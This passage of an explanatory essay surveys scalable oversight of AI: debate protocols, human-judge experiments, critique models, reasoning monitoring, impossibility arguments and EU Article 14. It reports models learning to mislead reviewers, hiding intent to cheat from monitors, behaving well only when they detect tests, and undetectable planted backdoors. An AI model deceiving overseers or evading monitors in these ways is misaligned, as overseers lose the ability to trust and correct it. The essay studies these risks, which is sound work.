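| 1 | 60 | 70 and 50 | 56 and 44 | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | 65 and 75 | 60 and 52 | 75 |
| 3 | 75 | 80 and 70 | 64 and 40 | 70 |

The last challenge concerns a single ending, so the judge works out its score, gets 40 instead of Alice's 70, and rules against her. If Alice's figures had all been correct, Bob could have picked any path and found nothing wrong. For a plan with twenty chance nodes on every path, the judge would read 40 figures and score one ending out of 1,048,576. The same procedure works if the planner also has choices to make. Alice names an action at each decision node, and if no plan averages 60, her claim is false whichever actions she names.

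Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. A judge limited to polynomial time can settle problems in NP if one adviser gives her certificates. With two debaters who play perfectly, she can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. A computer can turn any such problem into a game of polynomial length in which the first player can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. The debaters play the game, and the judge only has to check who won. Debates of this kind can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory could search the whole game one branch at a time.

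This result and those on planning together indicate which questions about plans debate could settle for an overseer, though that is an inference from two separate theorems. Goldsmith and colleagues list the question of whether a good enough plan exists, when the planner can see everything, as PSPACE-complete for polynomial horizons and EXP-complete in general. Ideal debaters could therefore settle it for polynomial horizons in front of a polynomial-time judge. They couldn't settle the general problem unless PSPACE and EXP are the same class, which most researchers doubt but nobody has disproved. Rintanen proved that the general problem is 2-EXP-complete when the planner sees only some things. Debaters couldn't settle that version in front of such a judge, because 2-EXP is proven to be larger than PSPACE.

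Even when debate works, the judge learns only that the claim about the plan is right. She hasn't seen most of the plan and couldn't repair it. Her verdict also depends on the one point where the debate ends, so a dishonest debater has a reason to steer towards points she is likely to misjudge.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob won because he knew the true average of every half. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, but a real debater may know that a claim is false without knowing which part of it is wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this difficulty in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), after trials in which people debated physics questions.

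For example, suppose that in a debate Alice claims a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding either factor. Alice divides the range where the smaller factor must lie into two halves and says that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which. If he guesses, and keeps guessing as Alice goes on halving the range, his chance of still being on the right track after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. It would take about 1,000 rounds to get down to a single number. Alice doesn't need to know the factor to make these claims, so lying takes her very little effort. In this case Bob could simply show the judge the quick test, but on many questions he would have no such test.

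*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes Bob's job from finding the flaw in Alice's argument to estimating probabilities. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice then chooses a part and argues that Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. Bob only has to give estimates that Alice can't reliably improve on.

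Suppose Alice splits the range into 1,000 equal blocks, and Bob gives each block a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is, so she can't show any of these estimates is wrong. But together the estimates imply that about one block contains a factor, so they don't support her claim that the number is prime.

This caution can also hurt an honest prover. Her argument might need 1,000 steps, all of them correct. If Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance of being correct and treats the steps as independent, he gives the conclusion only a 37% chance. Correcting his estimate for one step to 100% barely helps her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee her success only for stable arguments, where small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. For these arguments, an honest debater needs only about as much computing power as her opponent. An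 average of 1,000 measurements is stable, while a long mathematical proof usually isn't, though Lean can check a proof instead. Nobody knows how many of the questions an overseer will face have stable arguments.

### Experiments with human judges

The first experiments with human judges gave mixed results. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short written arguments for two opposing answers didn't help people with hard reading questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people who had read a story debate live before judges who hadn't. The debaters could reveal short quotations from the story. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter than the sessions with a single expert.

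Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without any help. The judges without help had neither the story nor an expert, which is a weaker baseline than Michael's, so the larger gap here may not mean that debate helped more. Selecting more persuasive debaters also made judges more accurate.

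In both studies the judges could have understood the text but weren't shown it, so a genuine quotation worked as a small certificate. An overseer of advanced AI may have all the documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared these two situations, using AI models as judges. When the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see, judges did clearly better with debate than alone. On tasks without hidden information, such as mathematics and logic problems, the results were mixed.

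In a newer study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people who already held mainstream or sceptical views on Covid-19 and climate change to judge factual claims about these subjects. Judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate, depending on the subject, when two AI advisers argued opposite sides than when they had a single adviser. Sceptical judges also improved, but less than those with mainstream views. The researchers needed claims with known answers to score the judges, so the experiment can't show how debate performs when experts don't know the answer.

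Another method is to have an AI model point out faults and leave the decision to a person. In an OpenAI experiment from 2022, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's criticisms. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues trained a model to criticise computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the model's criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also invented faults, but people working with it invented fewer than the model did alone.

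How much an assistant helps depends on what it shows. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. When the assistant showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and evidence, which they could check themselves, they were better at telling when to trust it.

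An AI system can also learn to convince reviewers that wrong answers are correct. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using a common training method that rewards answers people approve of. Reviewers, who had three to ten minutes per answer, approved more answers after the model was trained this way, but its answers were correct no more often than before. The share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks.

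*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used games between AI models to estimate how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. It measured ability with the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about 9% on average. At a 400-point gap, an overseer helped by trusted models of intermediate strength succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game but only 10% of the time at finding hidden flaws in code. These figures depend on the games, and no comparable experiment has tested human overseers across such a wide range of ability gaps.

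Overseers can also split the work into pieces. In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise sections of a book and then summarise the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the whole book. Readers of the book rated about 5% of the final summaries as highly as a typical human-written summary. Splitting a text this way can lose a detail in chapter two that matters only in chapter thirty. The Claude agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem avoided this problem. They proved 30,300 smaller theorems and used 29,500 in the final proof, and Lean checked both the pieces and how they fitted together. A supervisor who splits up an emergency plan has no equivalent of Lean to check whether two sections need the same van.

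### Written reasoning as evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is one of the easiest ways to review their work. This reasoning would be good evidence if models always wrote down what influenced their answers. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by putting hints about the answers into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

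Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks, and it learned to hide the intention while continuing to cheat. A statement such as "I'll edit the score file" still gives an overseer something to investigate, but the absence of such statements doesn't show that the model behaved well.

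### Why plans are harder to certify than proofs

Lean could check that the traveller's plan gets her to the city by 11.45 in every case in her table of arrival times, but not that the table is accurate. A proof about a plan is always about some description of the world. If a landslide closes the road, the traveller will be late even though the proof is still valid. Matt Pines, the chief executive of Physical Superintelligence, drew the same contrast between mathematics and physics, where people have to test a computed result by experiment.

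The goal of a plan is also harder to state than a theorem. Experts could vet Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians have long agreed on what it means. No library contains an agreed definition of a safe evacuation or a fair hospital rota. Someone has to write one, and a planner that searches hard may find a plan that satisfies the definition but that whoever wrote it would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

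Even with a perfect description and a clear goal, there may be no short certificate that a plan succeeds at least 90% of the time. Nobody knows a general way to write one, because the claim depends on adding up the probabilities of a huge number of possible courses of events. Plans that leave the order of some steps open appear to be harder still. Ten such steps have 3,628,800 possible orders, and a cautious checker has to be sure that even the worst order is acceptable. Ideal debaters could settle both kinds of claim, since Goldsmith and colleagues place them within PSPACE. The judge would still have to score an ending, though, and while this took only a calculation in the example with Alice and Bob, a debate about a plan for an epidemic would require a forecast of what people and a virus will do.

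When people carry out a plan many times, its results can partly make up for their not understanding it. Carter points out in *The Legibility Problem* (2026) that players trust chess engines whose moves they can't explain, and that doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for decades without fully knowing how it works. Engines have played many games with clear results, and metformin went through animal studies and clinical trials. A plan that people will carry out only once can't have such a record when they decide whether to approve it.

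## Arguments over whether an overseer must understand the whole system

Some writers think people can oversee advanced AI without fully understanding it, much as doctors prescribe metformin without knowing exactly how it works. Others think AI is becoming so hard to follow that no overseer will know enough to do the job. Hardly anyone expects overseers to understand everything, so the disagreement is mostly about how much they need to know and whether they can still learn it.

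### The warning that time is short

In a June 2026 article in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argue that even partial understanding of AI helps people catch risks before it is too late to undo them, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. They warn that AI is changing in ways that make such understanding harder to get, so there is less and less time to keep it intelligible.

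Horvitz and West name two kinds of opacity. Operational opacity arises when AI systems design and refine other AI systems. People can see the results but find it harder to explain what produces them. Interactional opacity arises when AI agents exchange messages mainly with one another and drift away from language people can follow. The pair also worry about how models behave in tests:

| Danger | Proposal |
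|---|---|
| AI systems improve other AI systems in ways nobody can explain | These systems should also produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine |
| Agents' messages drift away from human language | Researchers should study networks of agents and encourage communication that people can follow |
| Models give the answers evaluators expect | Developers should add tests that resemble actual use |

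Their first premise is sound, since the crew of Qantas flight 32 landed safely with only a partial understanding of the damage. The evidence that understanding is getting harder is mixed. Carter reports that users registered more than 2.5 million AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI that appeared in January 2026, and that some of the agents stopped using English. But Carter says Moltbook is much closer to "AI slop" than to science. Meanwhile, researchers' tools are improving. For example, Anthropic published its Jacobian lens a month after the warning. Whether the window is narrowing depends on whether AI's complexity is growing faster than people's ability to study it, and nobody has a good measure of either.

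The first proposal also has a weakness, because an AI system's explanation can be wrong. Claude, for example, described the school method of addition after using a different one. Evidence that people can check, such as a repeatable experiment, would be more useful than the explanation.

### What the impossibility arguments prove

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On monitorability of AI* (2024) that the difficulty is permanent. He had already argued that nobody can fully explain, predict or control advanced AI. In this paper he adds that some of its capabilities are impossible to foresee, however closely people monitor it.

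His formal definition sets a high standard. For any input, the monitor must predict which of a set *U* of advanced capabilities the system might show. He writes this as

*M*(*A*): *I* → *P*(*U*),

where *A* is the AI system, *I* is the set of inputs and *P*(*U*) is the set of all possible combinations of capabilities. With twenty capabilities there are 1,048,576 combinations, and Yampolskiy treats such numbers as a sign of how hard the task is. But a forecaster who predicts which of twenty towns will have rain also chooses among 1,048,576 combinations, and she makes only twenty yes/no forecasts.

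He has better support from a result by Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann, who concluded that an observer can't always tell from a robot's program whether it will obey a given set of rules. A standard argument shows why. Suppose a perfect checker could read any program and correctly determine whether it will ever break a rule. Somebody could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The prediction would be wrong, so there can't be a perfect checker.

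This argument applies only to a checker that must give a definite answer for every program, not to one that may answer "don't know". A type checker, for example, rejects some harmless programs in order to exclude every program with a certain kind of fault. An overseer could likewise approve only the systems she can check, even though no method can sort all safe systems from all unsafe ones. She could also limit what a system is able to do, just as a fuse that cuts the power at 90 degrees protects a heater no matter what program runs it. For large language models, however, nobody has a checker that can guarantee much of importance, so at present the answer would nearly always be "don't know".

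Yampolskiy also cites a proof by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues about backdoors, which are hidden ways to change a model's answer by slightly altering its input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. For certain kinds of model, this holds even if the tester can read every number inside the model. The proof gives an overseer a good reason to find out who trained a model, but it concerns deliberate sabotage and doesn't show that ordinary training creates such backdoors.

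Yampolskiy's other arguments are suggestive at most. He compares monitoring to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and says that people must stop an AI system from learning before they can assess its state. But researchers can copy a model and study the copy. He also says that emergent capabilities are undetectable in advance by definition, but that leaves open how many dangerous capabilities are emergent in that sense. Some researchers have found that capabilities that seem to appear suddenly already existed in a weaker form in smaller models. Yampolskiy fairly replies that this doesn't help with capabilities nobody thinks to test for.

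One of his examples is Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during tests. An AI system might also behave well only when it detects a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did to some extent in the blackmail experiment. But researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, much as Horvitz and West recommend testing AI in realistic conditions. The case shows only that a system can fool one monitor.

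Together, these arguments make it unreasonable to promise that anyone has foreseen everything an advanced AI system can do. But they don't establish how large the remaining risk is, and an overseer needs an estimate of that risk to decide whether to use the system.

### Governing what nobody understands whole

People already govern many things that nobody understands as a whole. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7%, and nobody has to know why it fell. If AI is similar enough to markets, aircraft and large organisations, people should be able to govern it without understanding all of it.

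Scientists also rely on methods they can't follow in full. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) notes that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate an answer from many random trials, even though the simulations were inscrutable in practice. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes the philosopher Emily Sullivan's view that what limits scientific understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is about. On this view, a doctor can learn from an opaque model that recognises skin cancer if other research connects the patterns it uses to the disease.

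Samuel Arbesman's book *Overcomplicated* (2016) applies a similar attitude to technology. In a summary of the book, Arbesman (2023) says that even the experts who made some technologies no longer really understand them. He recommends thinking about them more like a biologist than a physicist. According to a passage that Farnam Street quotes, the parts of a physical system, such as the particles of a gas, are often identical and interact in uniform ways, while living things are usually more complicated. A field naturalist collects specimens and notes exceptions long before she has a general theory. An engineer can likewise collect and note a system's odd failures, and make small changes to see what happens.

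This is good advice for learning about a system, but it doesn't show when the system is safe to use. Arbesman himself warns that technologies can seem robust until a minor disturbance causes a catastrophe, in an article reprinted in Low (2016), *Overcomplicated Technology and the Need for Biological Thinking*. Years of collecting might not turn up that disturbance.

Dean Ball, who wrote the Hyperdimensional essay on computational irreducibility, objects to rules that demand a full explanation. A US Senate policy paper suggested that opaque AI may be unacceptable where the law requires people to understand how a system works. Ball replies that neural networks are "emergent orders", a term he takes from Friedrich Hayek's account of markets. Such orders result from what people do, but nobody designs them, so there may be no rational plan for an inspector to find. He adds that, if Wolfram is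 right, making a model easier to understand would make it less powerful.

Even if Ball is right, an opaque model may still be unsuitable for some jobs. If a law entitles a person to know why a bank refused her a loan, for example, the bank could use a simpler model for that decision. If models that people can understand do perform somewhat worse, people have to decide how much performance to give up for each use, and they may reasonably give up more for a weapon than for a film recommendation.

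### Where the comparison breaks down

People have a flawed record of governing markets, as the 2008 financial crisis showed. Governments mostly improve their rules after something has gone wrong, which works only if the first failure is survivable. Aircraft have a much better safety record, even though nobody keeps a whole airliner in mind. But engineers understand each part of an airliner and how the parts should fit together, while nobody understands most of the parts of a large AI model.

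A record of safe use has to be very long to rule out rare failures. If a system fails with probability *p* at each use, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Being reasonably confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million uses without a failure. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, enough to build such a record. An AI system that people use 1,000 times a day and that its developer updates every 90 days has only 90,000 uses per version. Even if none of them fails, that rules out only failure rates above about one in 30,000.

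The track record of an earlier version helps only if the new version behaves the same way, and users may be unable to tell whether it does. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes this problem, in which a system answers the same question differently after an update and the user doesn't know why. The reason may be in a technical document that she has no time to find before she has to decide. A track record is also weak evidence of how a system will behave in situations unlike those the record covers.

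Speed is another difference. A 15-minute halt gives traders time to think. If an AI system can do harm in ten seconds and its overseer needs a minute to understand an alarm, she can't prevent the harm. An automatic cut-off might act in time, but only against dangers its designer thought of.

Finally, an AI system may model the people who oversee it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that leading models detect safety evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy. Suppose a dangerous model recognises 80% of tests, passes those, and fails the rest. One test has a 20% chance of catching it. Ten tests have an 89% chance if it recognises each one independently, but if they all share a telltale feature, it may pass all ten.

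Companies also try to mislead inspectors, so the comparison with organisations partly holds. But prosecutors can question a company's engineers and seize its documents. Inspectors under nuclear treaties can count physical material, but an AI system's capabilities have no physical quantity to count.

### Control and oversight

An overseer can manage some of these dangers without understanding the whole system, depending on her job. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, and call the two together supervision. Control operates before or during a system's use and aims to prevent failures. Oversight, which they define narrowly, means reviewing what has happened, or working through management and policy, to detect failures, correct them or give people reasons to avoid future ones. Oversight can prevent a failure only by triggering some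 form of control.

Imagine an AI system that sets the flow of a drug through a hospital pump. Three kinds of supervision require different knowledge:

| Method | What someone has to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Control: the pump has a fixed maximum dose | The highest safe dose for every drug and kind of patient | The hospital starts using a drug that the limits don't cover |
| Active oversight: a nurse watches and can stop the pump | The early signs of a wrong dose | Frequent false alarms make her slow to react |
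| Passive oversight: a pharmacist reviews the records each week | What a wrong dose looks like in the records | He finds the error after it has harmed the patient |

None of these people has to know how the AI system chose the dose. But whoever sets the limit has to foresee every situation where it matters, and the nurse and pharmacist have to recognise a failure when they see one. Manheim and Homewood consider this ability to detect failures essential to all oversight. A second reviewer can catch a failure that the first missed through carelessness, but not one that neither of them knows how to recognise.

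They suggest a simple measure of supervision, which multiplies its coverage by its detection rate and its remedy rate. If supervision covers 80% of possible failures, and people detect half of those and fix 90% of the ones they detect, then 36% of possible failures get fixed. Fixing every detected failure would raise this only to 40%, while detecting every covered failure would raise it to 72%. The measure depends on an estimate of coverage, which nobody can make reliably if a system might fail in ways that nobody has listed.

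The assumptions behind a supervision method can also stop being true. A self-driving car might rely on a passenger to take over in heavy rain, which won't work if parents start using the car to send their children to school alone. Manheim and Homewood therefore want developers to document, for each risk, how the supervision works, what it assumes and how it can fail. They are hopeful about supervising limited, well-understood systems this way, but for many proposed autonomous systems they warn against treating either control or oversight as enough.

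### Overseers who lose their skills

An overseer who knows enough at first may later lose that knowledge. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that "the more advanced a control system is", the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. She was writing about industrial plants, where automation left operators to monitor the machines and take over when something went wrong. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner keeps overshooting. But Bainbridge pointed out that such skills deteriorate without use, so the operator may be out of practice when she has to take over.

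In 2026, the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argued similarly that better AI can weaken oversight, because overseers maintain their judgement by doing the work that AI now does for them. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may get worse at noticing what a contract has left out. People also tend to trust a system that is usually right. In some flight-simulator studies, professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, even though they had the information to notice.

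That may be true, but weaker oversight doesn't always mean worse results. Suppose an overseer reviews 4,400 decisions a year. If the system gets one in 1,000 wrong and she catches 90% of the errors, she misses 0.44 errors a year. If the system improves to one error in 10,000 and she becomes so complacent that she catches only half, she misses 0.22 a year. Missing fewer errors isn't reassuring if the remaining ones are the most harmful, and because the system now makes only about one error every two years, she'll have little chance to learn what they look like.

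The World Economic Forum essay recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot, and says to judge overseers by whether they could still do the job unaided. That standard is too strict where checking is much easier than doing. Someone who could never have found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture can confirm it with a page of algebra. The standard is more reasonable for a radiologist, because confirming that a scan is clear takes much the same skill as reading it without help.

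Practice can preserve an expert's skill, but it is unlikely to raise her to the level of a system that does better than she ever did. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts score about 65% and the leading model about 94%, according to the essay. Bainbridge's operators didn't face this limit, since they or their colleagues had once run the plant by hand.

### What European law requires

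Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some that employers use for hiring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply each system in a form that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation
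- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

An overseer mainly needs to predict what the system can and can't do, and to be able to stop it. She doesn't have to be able to explain how it works inside. The Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) quotes the European Commission's original proposal as requiring overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. Nobody could be sure of meeting that standard for a system with undiscovered capabilities. The final wording is more realistic, but it leaves open which capacities are relevant and how well someone must understand them.

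It is also unclear how an inspector would test an overseer's ability to detect failures, a question that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses. One possible test is to add known errors to the output she reviews and count how many she overrides. Unlike an attendance record or a signature, this would measure that ability.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring or law enforcement, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It also weakened a rule that had required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, so that they now have to take measures to support their staff's learning. High-risk systems already on the market when Article 14 takes effect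 are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
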